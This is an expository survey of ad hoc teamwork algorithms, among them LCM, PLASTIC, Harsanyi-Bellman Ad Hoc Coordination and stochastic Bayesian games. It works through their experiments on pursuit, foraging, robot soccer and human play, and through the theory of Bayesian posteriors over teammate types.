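The ad hoc agent has an ordered list of n features and knows that only the first K matter, but it doesn't know K. For example, suppose each agent has two actions and the teammate remembers at most five rounds. The agent could learn a separate prediction for each of the 1,024 possible five-round histories, but if the teammate remembers only two rounds, 16 predictions would be enough.

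Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, LCM, keeps a model of every size from 0 to n features and compares each with the next larger one. If the extra feature matters, the two models' predictions will eventually differ by more than chance would explain. LCM picks the smallest model after which no added feature changes the predictions significantly.

It then plans with RMax, an algorithm published by Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2003. RMax assumes that rarely visited situations are very rewarding, so the agent tries them. LCM also occasionally explores to gather data for a model of random size. Otherwise it could settle on a model that looks adequate only because the agent has seen too little of the teammate's behaviour.

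With high probability, LCM comes within 5ε of the best possible average payoff, where ε is an error margin that the designer sets. The number of rounds this takes grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

N_K · n³ · T³ / ε⁷

where N_K is the number of possible values of the first K features together and T is the number of rounds that the agent plans ahead. The important term is N_K, which is 16 instead of 1,024 in the example above. But halving ε multiplies the bound by 128. Chakraborty and Stone ran no experiments, so it isn't clear how long LCM would take in practice.

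If the teammate is not Markovian, or uses a feature missing from the list, LCM falls back on the payoff the agent can guarantee against any partner. In table M1 from earlier sections, that payoff is about 14.9 out of 40.

LCM can explore without risking a permanent loss because Chakraborty and Stone assume that any fixed policy for the agent earns the same long-run average from every starting point. This assumption rules out permanent mistakes like those in the four-agent game. Taken literally, it also rules out the best-response teammate in M1, because an agent that always repeats its last action earns 25 forever if it starts with a0 and 40 if it starts with a2. Starting with a0 is harmless in M1, though, because the agent can always move to a2 later. Chakraborty and Stone say that their result extends to games where the starting point matters, but only with a different definition of the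 best achievable payoff.

### Choosing among known policies in a chase

Both of these models are repeated matrix games without movement. In *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) ran the first experiments on ad hoc teamwork in a more complex setting, using the evaluation method from the 2010 challenge. Four predators chase a randomly moving prey on a square grid. An agent that leaves one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side, so there are no corners, and all four predators are needed to surround the prey. The score is the number of steps until they surround it.

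Three of the predators follow policies that the ad hoc agent may or may not know. Barrett and colleagues wrote four such policies:

- Greedy predators go to the nearest free cell next to the prey and largely ignore each other.
- Teammate-aware predators give the closest cells to whoever is farthest away, and expect the others to do the same.
- Greedy probabilistic predators behave like greedy ones but sometimes take a longer route.
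- Probabilistic destinations predators pick a new target cell at each step and gradually close in.

In the experiments, an agent that knew its teammates' policy and planned its moves around it could do much better than one that behaved like them. On a 5 × 5 grid, four greedy predators needed 7.74 steps on average. When an ad hoc agent following the exact optimal policy replaced one of them, the average fell to 5.19.

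Computing that policy took about 12 hours, and doing so for larger grids was infeasible. Barrett and colleagues therefore also used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the promising ones. The search took less than a minute per chase and needed 5.50 steps.

A wrong model of the teammates can be worse than no model. Four teammate-aware predators needed 7.41 steps, whereas the team needed 9.92 when the ad hoc agent planned optimally for greedy teammates but was paired with teammate-aware ones. A wrong model did little harm with the two probabilistic policies, probably because their likely moves overlap and any plan for them has to allow for unexpected moves.

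If the ad hoc agent knows only that its teammates follow one of the four policies, it can update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. For one position on the grid, Barrett and colleagues list how likely each policy is to make each move. This is enough to calculate the effect of a single observation, starting from equal probabilities:

| Policy | Chance of moving to cell B | Posterior after that move |
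|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 1 | 0.40 |
| **Teammate-aware** | 0 | 0 |
| **Greedy probabilistic** | 0.879 | 0.36 |
| **Probabilistic destinations** | 0.596 | 0.24 |

One move rules out the teammate-aware policy but does little to distinguish the others. The tree search samples the teammates' policies according to their probabilities, so the agent can plan before it is sure which policies they follow.

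In the experiments, this uncertainty slowed the team very little. On a 20 × 20 grid with teammates that followed the probabilistic destinations policy, the team needed 27.83 steps if the ad hoc agent had to identify the policy, 26.14 if it knew the policy from the start, and 173.46 if it copied its teammates. When each of the three teammates could follow a different policy, which gives 64 combinations, the team needed 20.19 steps. It needed 96.32 if the agent copied one of the four policies at random.

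Barrett and colleagues then used predators that computer science students had written for a class, none of which were on the agent's list. On the 20 × 20 grid, the agent's team caught the prey in 26.47 steps, compared with 37.83 for the students' complete teams. The agent apparently needed only a policy that resembled the true one in the positions that came up. On the 5 × 5 grid, also learning a new model during the chase helped more, reducing the time from 10.26 steps to 7.98. This is surprising because the model had only about 27 moves to learn from by the end of an average chase and predicted just 26% of moves correctly. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it helped mainly by making the agent consider moves that the four known policies would never make.

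### PLASTIC: a list built from experience

Someone has to write the policies on the list. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, describe an algorithm called PLASTIC that learns them from earlier teammates. They also changed the way the agent updates its beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, one move that a model considers impossible eliminates it for good, even if the model is right about nearly everything else. PLASTIC instead multiplies each model's weight by

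1 − η · (1 − P(action | model))

where P(action | model) is the probability that the model gave to the observed action and η is at most 0.5. With η = 0.1, the move to cell B would lower the probability of the teammate-aware policy from 25% to about 23% instead of to zero. The agent learns more slowly but can recover from a misleading observation.

PLASTIC-Model, one of two versions of PLASTIC, learns to predict the moves of each past team and plans with tree search. In one pursuit test, it watched 28 student teams for 50,000 steps each and then joined a 29th it had never seen. It caught the prey more often than an agent that copied its new teammates, but less often than an agent that had also observed the new team beforehand.

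PLASTIC-Policy is meant for tasks that are too complex to simulate accurately. It learns a complete policy for playing with each past team, then uses the policy it learned with the team most like its current teammates. The researchers tested it in simulated robot soccer, where attackers try to score against defenders in one half of the field. The teammates came from seven programs, six of them entries in the 2013 RoboCup competition, and the agent had practised for 100,000 short games with each.

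In two-against-two games, PLASTIC-Policy gave the correct team the highest probability 90% of the time after five games. A bandit algorithm, which tried the seven policies and tracked how often each led to a goal, needed about 1,750 games even to match a single policy trained on data from all seven teams. PLASTIC-Policy updates its beliefs after every action, so it gets more information per game than the bandit, which learns only from one noisy result. But the teammates always came from one of the seven programs the agent had practised with, so this test measures how quickly it recognises a familiar team.

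## How does a stochastic Bayesian game represent unknown teammates?

The pursuit experiments have changing states, but their designers described the problem in terms of that one task. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) defines the stochastic Bayesian game (SBG), a model meant to fit many tasks and many kinds of teammate. It takes its changing states from Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games and its treatment of unknown players from John Harsanyi's Bayesian games.

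### Shapley's states and Harsanyi's types

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) describes a game that moves between states. In each state the players choose actions at the same time, and the joint action determines their payoffs and the probability of each next state. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game.

Shapley's own games had two players with opposed interests, a finite number of states, and some chance of ending at every step, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Stochastic game*. In such games, both players have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Fink later extended the existence of such an equilibrium to many players with different payoffs. This result is of little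 use to an ad hoc agent, because the agent would have to know its teammates' payoffs to compute the equilibrium, and its teammates would have to follow it too.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) studied players who do not know each other's payoffs. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end.

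Harsanyi avoided this regress with an imaginary lottery that gives each player a type before the game starts. The type fixes the player's payoffs and what the player knows about the others. Players see only their own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities. Each firm can therefore calculate what the other firm would believe under each type that firm might have. The standard solution of such a Bayesian game is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player, whatever their type, plays a best response to the other players' policies, averaged over the types those players may have.

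Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) report in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that some game theorists objected to the assumption that the players know the true probabilities. The assumption fails for a rescue robot, because nobody has a list of all its possible partners and the chance of meeting each one.

### The combined model

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their model in level-based foraging, a simulated task in which robots collect food on a grid. Each robot and each item of food occupies a cell and has a level. A group of one to four robots can load an item if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each robot in the group then receives a reward equal to the item's level. A robot loses 0.01 on every step in which it loads nothing.

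| Component | Meaning | In level-based foraging |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states, including a starting state and terminal states in which the task is complete | Positions of the robots and the remaining food; terminal when no food is left |
| N | The players | The robots |
| Aᵢ | The actions of player i | Move in one of four directions, or load |
| Θᵢ | The type space of player i | Every rule by which the robot could behave |
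| uᵢ(s, a, θᵢ) | Player i's payoff for joint action a in state s, given its type | The item's level, or −0.01 |
| πᵢ(H, aᵢ, θᵢ) | The probability that player i chooses aᵢ after history H, given its type | For example, always move towards the nearest food |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that joint action a leads from state s to s′ | A robot moves if the next cell is free |
| Δ(t, θ) | The probability that the players have types θ at step t | For example, robot 2 always has the nearest-food type |

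The history H contains all states and joint actions so far. Suppose the ad hoc agent and robot 2, both of level 1, stand next to the last item, which has level 2. One step of play goes as follows:

1. The type distribution Δ assigns the types, and each player learns only its own. Robot 2 gets the nearest-food type.
2. Each player's policy turns the history into action probabilities. Robot 2 loads. The ad hoc agent, which cannot see robot 2's type, also decides to load.
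3. Both robots earn 2, the item disappears, and the game ends because no food is left.

If the ad hoc agent had walked away, both robots would have lost 0.01 and the game would have continued with step 1.

Each player has its own payoff function, so the model does not require a common payoff. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also used it for the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, and *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) applies it to two hostile sides.

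### Teammates that learn and teammates that switch

In an SBG, a policy may depend on the whole history, not only the current state, so a single type can represent a teammate that learns. For example, the blind Q-learner from the 1996 teaching experiments behaves differently from one round to the next, but its starting values, its learning rule and the history of play determine the probability of its next action. Its type is the program, which doesn't change. Similarly, a type can represent a teammate that reasons about the ad hoc agent's beliefs.

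Teammates may also change for reasons unrelated to the history, for example when an operator installs new software. The type distribution represents such changes. It is static if its probabilities are the same at every step and dynamic otherwise. It is pure if one assignment of types is certain at each step and mixed otherwise:

| | Pure | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | Robot 2 always seeks the nearest food | At every step, robot 2 seeks the nearest food with probability 0.7 and otherwise follows the group |
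| **Dynamic** | Robot 2 seeks the nearest food for 50 steps and then follows the group | As above, but the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.2 over time |

With a mixed distribution, a teammate's type is drawn again at every step, whereas in Harsanyi's model it is drawn once. If someone picks a robot at random before the task and it then behaves consistently, its type distribution is pure, even though the ad hoc agent doesn't know which type it has. Δ depends on the step number but not on what happens during the task. A teammate that stops cooperating because the ad hoc agent failed to do its part therefore keeps the same type, and that type's policy depends on past events. The 2015 article by Albrecht and colleagues simplifies the model by dropping the dependence on time, which leaves only pure and mixed distributions.

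### Flexibility and efficiency

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measure an ad hoc agent α in a game Γ against a set D of type distributions, which lists the combinations of teammates it may meet. Flexibility is the average probability that the agent completes the task. Efficiency is its average payoff per step in the tasks it completes. In symbols,

F(α | Γ, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ_Δ Σ_ρ Pr(ρ | Γ, Δ)

E(α | Γ, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ_Δ Σ_ρ [Pr(ρ | Γ, Δ) / C_Δ] · U(ρ)^r₁ / t(ρ)^r₂

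where Δ runs over the distributions in D, ρ runs over all possible courses of the game that reach a terminal state, U(ρ) is the agent's total payoff along the way and t(ρ) is the number of steps. C_Δ is the total probability of completing the task under Δ. The exponents r₁ and r₂ set the relative importance of payoff and time, and both are 1 in the experiments.

The ad hoc coordination problem is to maximise F and E without knowing the other players' true type spaces, and therefore without knowing Δ. The agent knows the game's other components, including the effects of actions.

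The definition does not specify how to weigh the two measures against each other, and they can conflict. Suppose there are two possible teammates. With the first, agent A completes half of its tasks, each in 10 steps for a payoff of 5. With the second, it completes every task, earning 5 in 25 steps. A's flexibility is 0.75 and its efficiency is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. Agent B does the same but also completes the tasks that A fails, taking 50 steps to earn 5. B's flexibility is 1, but its efficiency is (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, because the slow successes now count towards the average.

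Exact calculation is infeasible except in very simple games, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimate both measures from K sample games. They divide the efficiency total by all K games, not just the completed ones. In the example, this gives 0.225 for A and 0.25 for B, which reverses the ranking. The estimate is arguably the more sensible measure because it penalises failure, but it does not converge to the efficiency they define, although they state that it does.

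### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

The true type space contains infinitely many policies, so the designer has to guess. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), the method that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy derive from the model, works as follows:

1. The designer gives the ad hoc agent a hypothesised type space for each teammate. Every type is a program that takes in the history and returns action probabilities.
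2. After each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the posterior probability of each type.
3. For each of its own actions, the agent predicts what its teammates will do under every combination of types and weights these predictions by the posterior.
4. It adds the value of the states that may follow, assuming that it will choose its best action there too.
5. It takes the action with the highest total, choosing at random if there is a tie.

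Steps 3 and 4 correspond to two formulas that refer to each other:

E(aᵢ) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_b π(b | H, θ) · Q(aᵢ, b)

Q(aᵢ, b) = Σ_s′ T(s, (aᵢ, b), s′) · [uᵢ + γ · max E(aᵢ′)]

Here b is a combination of the teammates' actions, π(b | H, θ) is the probability of b if the teammates have types θ, and aᵢ′ is the agent's next action in state s′. The first formula comes from the Bayesian Nash equilibrium but uses the posterior instead of Harsanyi's known lottery. The second is a version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursive formula for action values.

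Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use a formula from equilibrium theory but do not try to reach an equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, some of them poor, and an equilibrium gives no guidance once another player departs from it. They object mainly that equilibrium requires strong assumptions about how the other players behave, such as perfect rationality, whereas HBA needs only predictions of their actions.

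Suppose a teammate goes to the left or right side of a crate at each step, and the ad hoc agent earns 1 if it goes to the same side. The agent considers two types, which go left with probability 0.9 and 0.3, and at first it thinks them equally likely. It then sees the teammate go left twice. The posterior probability of the first type is

0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.405 / 0.45 = 0.9

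and the predicted chance of another left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Going left is therefore worth 0.84 on the next step and going right 0.16.

The 2011 pursuit agents already combined Bayes' rule with planning in a similar way, and Albrecht and colleagues describe them as using a variant of the same method. HBA generalizes the method to also cover teammates that learn and players with different payoffs.

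### Planning for what the agent will learn

In the crate example, planning matters if the agent can wait before picking a side. Suppose it has seen nothing yet, waiting one step gives no reward, and the game ends as soon as it picks a side. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going left immediately is worth 0.6.

If the agent waits one step, it sees a left with probability 0.6, and another left then has probability 0.75. It sees a right with probability 0.4, and another right then has probability 0.625. If it then follows the more likely side, it can expect 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting, which is better than acting immediately because the agent can use what it saw to choose a side.

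HBA as defined in 2013 would not wait, because it uses the posterior from the actual history at every point in the imagined future and so values waiting at only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In the 2015 version, the agent updates its posterior along each imagined future. Albrecht and colleagues point out that it then explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, without a separate exploration rule. This holds only if the true types are among the hypotheses. Some later papers still use the earlier form, including *E-HBA* (2019), which adapts the method to repeated games, and *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (2020).

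Either version requires a lot of computation. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions, so looking three steps ahead means comparing almost two million sequences. In practice, designers limit the depth of the search or sample some of the possible futures.

### Teammates that change or fit no hypothesis

Bayes' rule works badly if teammates can change type. Suppose one type always goes left and another always goes right, and the teammate switches from the first to the second after six steps. The six lefts rule out the type that always goes right, and the next move rules out the type that always goes left, so the posterior is no longer defined.

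Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's solution, the temporally reweighted posterior, adds up the probabilities of the observed actions under each type instead of multiplying them. Recent actions count for more. The weight of an action seen ξ steps ago is

f(ξ) = max(0, a − b(ξ − 1)^c)

where a, b and c are constants chosen by the designer. With the values from their experiment with human players (10, 0.05 and 3), the last six actions have weights of 10, 9.95, 9.6, 8.65, 6.8 and 3.75, and older ones have none. The always-right type then has a probability of 0.21 after one right, 0.41 after two and 0.61 after three.

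The disadvantage is that the agent never becomes sure of a teammate that doesn't change. In the crate example, two lefts would give the first type a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9, and further lefts would not raise it.

If no hypothesis fits, the agent can use a conceptual type to learn from the teammate's past actions. The type specifies which states the teammate is likely to treat as similar. To predict the next action, the agent looks at what the teammate did in similar states and gives more weight to recent actions and closer matches. If it has seen no similar state, it treats all actions as equally likely. For example, the agent might expect a foraging robot to act as it did the last time it stood in the same cell with the same food remaining, wherever the other robots are.

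Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested that version and three other conceptual types on an 8 × 8 grid, each as HBA's only hypothesis. HBA completed about 86% of tasks with each type, but it was most efficient with that version.

### Foraging with unfamiliar robots

The main foraging test used a 10 × 10 grid with three robots and eight items of food. The ad hoc agent had four hand-written types for its teammates:

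- One goes to the closest food.
- One goes to the food closest to the centre of the group.
- One goes to the closest food that it can load alone.
- One goes to the food closest to the group that the robots can load together.

All four hypothesised types could see the whole grid, but the real teammates either saw only part of it or were learning algorithms, so no hypothesised type matched them exactly. Each teammate also had a 20% chance of being defective, in which case it changed type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

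Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared HBA with three learning algorithms. JAL learns how often each player takes each action in each state and plans accordingly. CJAL does the same but also learns how these frequencies depend on its own action. WoLF-PHC gradually adjusts its own action probabilities, with a higher learning rate when it is losing. These are the results over 1,000 games:

| Ad hoc agent | Share of tasks completed |
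|---|---|
| HBA | 0.83 |
| CJAL | 0.749 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0.744 |
| JAL | 0.734 |
| Six human players | 1.00 |

HBA was also more than twice as efficient as the three learning algorithms when it used the ordinary posterior, and more than three times as efficient when it used the reweighted one. Its completion rate was about 11% higher than CJAL's, but that explains only a small part of this advantage if the estimates come from the procedure described above.

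The comparison is stronger evidence for the value of good hypotheses than for the value of HBA's formulas, because HBA started with four programs that closely resembled many of its teammates, while the other algorithms had to learn about their teammates during the game. The hypotheses also worked for teammates that used JAL or CJAL, apparently because these learners ended up behaving much like robots that go to the closest food. Adding conceptual types did not significantly improve efficiency.

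In this task, the human players did better than even a version of HBA that always knew its teammates' true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to the humans' greater ability to plan, so HBA's shallow planning probably limited its performance even when it knew the types.

In a smaller test, a single teammate changed type every 10 to 20 steps. HBA with the reweighted posterior was as efficient as the version that was always given the true type.

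### Games against exhibition visitors

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA against 427 visitors to the 2012 Royal Society Summer Science Exhibition, whose average age was about 17. Each visitor chose the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors and played two 20-round matches in random order, one against HBA and one against a learning algorithm, without knowing which was which.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which 186 people played, both players received 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. HBA's hypotheses included tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, and a player who always cooperates. In more than 28% of matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with CJAL. HBA's average payoff was not significantly different from CJAL's, but the two players'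 total was significantly higher with HBA, so the gain went mainly to the visitors.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to planning. HBA looked up to ten rounds ahead and could use its types to predict how a visitor would react in situations that had not yet come up, whereas CJAL needed experience of each situation. But their published planning procedure is cruder than the Bellman equation. It adds up the payoffs over all of HBA's possible later actions instead of selecting the best ones, as if HBA would act at random after the current round. Against tit-for-tat, this happens to produce the same choices as exact planning.

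The other 241 people played rock-paper-scissors, where HBA won 53.71% of the time and JAL 43.98%. HBA looked only one round ahead in this game, so planning further ahead could not explain its advantage. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that it detected changes in the visitors' behaviour sooner. The average payoffs were again statistically the same.

They also estimate that visitors used 8.25 types per match in rock-paper-scissors, each for 2.46 rounds, and 4.45 types in the prisoner's dilemma, each for 4.96 rounds. But they counted a change of type whenever HBA's most probable hypothesis changed. Someone who played at random throughout would also seem to switch often, so the figures are weak evidence that people alternate between simple strategies.

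### Interactive POMDPs and the claim to be first

Before the SBG, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, which also includes both a changing world and unknown players. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only noisy signals about the state. In the interactive version, the agent also has beliefs about models of the other agents. These models can include the other agents' beliefs, including their beliefs about the first agent.

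In one example, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other door gives 10, and listening gives −1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. It also hears creaks or silence, which indicate with 90% accuracy what the other agent did. It has to infer where the tiger is, what its partner has just done and what its partner believes. In a stochastic Bayesian game (SBG), both agents would see the tiger's position and each other's actions, so the only unknown would be how the partner chooses its actions.

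This generality brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi had avoided, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit how deeply the beliefs can nest. An agent that considers at most M models at each of l levels has to solve about M^l POMDPs, or 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Even with this limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) for a fixed number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

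HBA has no such levels. A designer who expects a teammate to reason about the ad hoc agent puts that reasoning inside one of the hypothesised types, and the agent needs only the type's output. The SBG also allows types to change during the game, while interactive POMDPs generally assume fixed types.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy are a little harsh in dismissing the solution methods for interactive POMDPs as "infeasible in most problems". *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) had already reduced the computation needed to track nested beliefs by representing them with random samples. Its main sampling method does not reduce the number of policies to compare, but the computation required for exact HBA also grows exponentially. The SBG is easier to use mainly because it assumes that the agent can observe more.

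Wang and colleagues call the SBG the "first complete theoretical model" for ad hoc teamwork with changing environments and unknown teammates. Their review of earlier models does not mention the interactive POMDP, which covers both and also allows for hidden states and actions. The description is fair if it means the first general model designed for this problem. Compared with the repeated matrix games, the SBG adds states, teammates that learn and an explicit gap between the true types and the agent's hypotheses. The quality of the agent's beliefs and decisions depends on the size of that gap, which the model does not specify.

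The SBG is still not a complete model, because it does not cover a robot that loses sight of its teammates or doesn't know what its own actions will do. Its set of players is also fixed, so no robot can arrive late or break down and leave.

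## When do beliefs about teammates' types lead to good decisions?

HBA, the planning method built on the stochastic Bayesian game (SBG), can choose well only if its beliefs predict what its teammates will do, including how they would respond to actions the ad hoc agent has not tried. Game theorists had studied a similar question for players who learn about each other by Bayes' rule.

### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

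Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs about each other's policies, and maximise their expected payoffs. They proved that such players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately if each player's beliefs give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, a condition called absolute continuity.

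A list of types meets the condition if the teammate's true type is on it with a prior above zero. If the list has ten equally likely types and one of them is true, the agent gives any course of play at least one tenth of its true probability. Rounds of bad predictions lower this ratio on average, and it cannot fall below one tenth, so the agent cannot predict badly in many rounds.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a teammate goes left with a fixed probability of 0.7, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over all probabilities from 0 to 1. This prior violates the condition because it gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.7, yet the agent's predictions still approach 0.7.

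Albrecht and colleagues extended the theorem to SBGs in which each teammate keeps one type. They prove it by treating the changing environment as an extra player, "nature", whose actions are the state transitions. For any error margin ε, there is a time after which the true probability of every possible future is within a fraction ε of the agent's estimate. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

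An agent can predict its teammate correctly without learning the teammate's type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the agent plays C or D, and both possible types answer C with C. After a D, the first type switches to D forever with probability 0.1, and the second does so with probability 0.5. An agent that always plays C predicts its teammate perfectly but learns nothing about the teammate's type. If the agent plays D once and the teammate switches, the posterior probability of the second type rises from 0.5 to 0.83. It then stays there, because both types now behave identically.

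An agent can also predict its teammate's actions correctly without knowing what a different action of its own would have led to. In table M1, (a0, b0) yields 25 and (a2, b2) yields 40. Suppose the teammate is either "stubborn" and always plays b0, or "responsive" and plays the best response to the agent's last action. As long as the agent plays a0, both types play b0.

With a discount factor of 0.9, playing a0 forever gives a total discounted payoff of 250. The useful test that sacrifices the least payoff is to play a1 once, return to a0, and see whether the teammate answers with b1. If the agent then plays as well as possible, this plan gives 235 with a stubborn teammate and 305.5 with a responsive one. Testing therefore raises the expected payoff only if the responsive type has a probability above about 0.21. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.2 should never test, so it gets 25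 per round forever, even if its teammate is responsive.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) concluded from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that the agent's expected payoffs will eventually be correct. This is true for the policy the agent follows, but not necessarily for the alternatives.

### Priors can have lasting effects

Mirsky and colleagues report that researchers commonly give all types the same prior probability. This choice may be harmful because, as the example above shows, a few observations may not correct a bad prior.

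Albrecht and colleagues tested the effect of priors in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. HBA had ten hypothesised types, including the true one, and often identified it within three to five rounds. Different priors still led to different long-run payoffs, even in matches of 10,000 rounds. The prior affected HBA's first few actions, and the other player adapted to them, which changed the rest of the match.

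HBA can recover from a bad start if it plans far enough ahead to find a way to bring the other player back. But planning a little further ahead can also make the prior matter more. If two types differ only in what they will do several rounds from now, the agent's prior over them can affect its first action only if it plans far enough ahead to reach that difference.

Albrecht and colleagues also computed priors automatically. Their "utility" prior is proportional to the tenth power of the payoff that HBA could earn in five rounds if it knew the type. With two types that would allow total payoffs of 20 and 15, the priors are about 0.95 and 0.05. The utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoff compared with a uniform prior. The "Stackelberg" prior, which uses the other player's payoff instead, raised that player's payoff and the players' combined payoff. A prior that gave more weight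 to a random half of the types had no consistent effect.

None of these priors is based on evidence about the partner's true type. They work by making HBA start out acting as if a good result is possible with its partner. If this assumption is wrong, the partner's actions soon correct HBA's beliefs. In a team with a common payoff, the utility and Stackelberg priors are identical.

### Which posterior suits which teammates

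Albrecht and colleagues compare the usual posterior, which they call the product posterior, with two alternatives, in results that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had partly published in 2014:

| Posterior | How it uses the observed actions | When it learns correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Multiplies their probabilities under each type | Each teammate keeps one type |
| **Sum** | Adds their probabilities under each type | Each teammate's type may be redrawn at every step, independently of the others |
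| **Correlated** | For each combination of types, multiplies the probabilities across teammates at each step, then adds over steps | As for the sum posterior, but the teammates' types may depend on each other |

If a teammate's type changes at every step, the product posterior can converge to the wrong belief. In the crate game from the previous section, the agent earns 1 for going to the same side as its teammate. If a coin toss picks the teammate's type before every move, and the two types go left with probability 0.9 and 0.3, the teammate goes left 60% of the time.

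Every left multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 3, and every right divides them by 7. The odds therefore fall over time unless the teammate goes left more than about 64% of the time. The product posterior settles on the second type, so the agent goes right. It earns 0.4 per round instead of 0.6, even though both true types are on its list.

The sum posterior for the first type converges to about 0.56. The true value is 0.5, but the agent now predicts left with probability 0.63 and chooses the better side.

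The error remains because the types are random and often choose the same action. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right probabilities if both the randomness and this overlap in actions disappear on average as the game continues. The randomness may well disappear if the teammates are learning algorithms that explore less over time. The designer has to prevent the overlap by choosing types that behave differently.

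The theorem also needs equal priors, a condition it does not state. Suppose one type always goes left, the other always goes right, and a coin toss picks between them at every step. Both sums grow at the same rate, so an agent that starts with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 keeps those probabilities forever. Strong enough evidence makes a positive prior irrelevant under the product posterior, but the prior always affects the sum posterior.

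The correlated posterior is for teams in which the teammates' types depend on each other. Suppose two teammates always go to opposite sides, but which of them goes left changes at random. The sum posterior treats each teammate separately, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The correlated posterior comes to rule out the two combinations that never occur. However, it needs a probability for every combination, so three teammates with ten possible types each require 1,000 probabilities instead of 30.

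### A predictable teammate that fits no type

All these results assume that the true types are on the agent's list. Suppose instead that the teammate in the crate game alternates between left and right, while the agent still considers only the two types that go left with probability 0.9 and 0.3.

A left followed by a right has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the first type and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the second. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second type by 7/3. If the types start out equally likely, the posterior for the second type is 0.70 after one pair, 0.93 after three and 0.986 after five.

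The agent ends up almost certain that its teammate goes right 70% of the time, so it always goes right. It expects to earn 0.7 per round but earns 0.5, the same as it would by tossing a coin. An agent that noticed the pattern in the teammate's moves would earn 1 every round. More observations only make the agent more confident, because Bayes' rule compares the listed types only with each other, neither of which depends on the previous move.

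The designer can solve this by adding a better type. Suppose a third type starts on a random side and then switches sides with probability 0.95 at each move. Even with a prior of 0.1, its posterior reaches 0.65 after four moves and 0.90 after six. The designer could also include a type that learns how the teammate's next move depends on its last one.

### Completing a task with wrong types

Wrong types do less harm if the agent has to coordinate only once. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the task ends as soon as both players choose the same side. The teammate alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Both types are wrong about half the time, but the agent completes the task by the second move.

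If the agent's only hypothesis is a teammate that goes right, left, right, left, the agent never succeeds, because it always expects the opposite of what the teammate does next. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can trap the agent in a situation where the agent believes it is about to succeed but would actually have to act differently to do so.

They compare the agent with an ideal one that knows the current and future types of all its teammates but otherwise plans in the same way. The guarantees become stronger as the agent's behaviour gets closer to the ideal:

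| Guarantee | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| If the ideal agent has some chance of success, so does the real one | The types are not critical, and every action the real agent chooses could truly lead to success |
| If the ideal agent is certain to succeed, so is the real one | The types are not critical, and the real agent only enters states that the ideal one might enter next |
| Both have the same probability of success | The types are not critical, the real agent only takes actions that the ideal one might take, and neither discounts the future |
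| Both have the same probability of success within any time limit | The two processes have a probabilistic bisimulation |

A probabilistic bisimulation groups equivalent states so that both processes move between the groups with the same probabilities. The agent can therefore have wrong beliefs, and even choose different actions, if the differences do not affect progress towards the goal.

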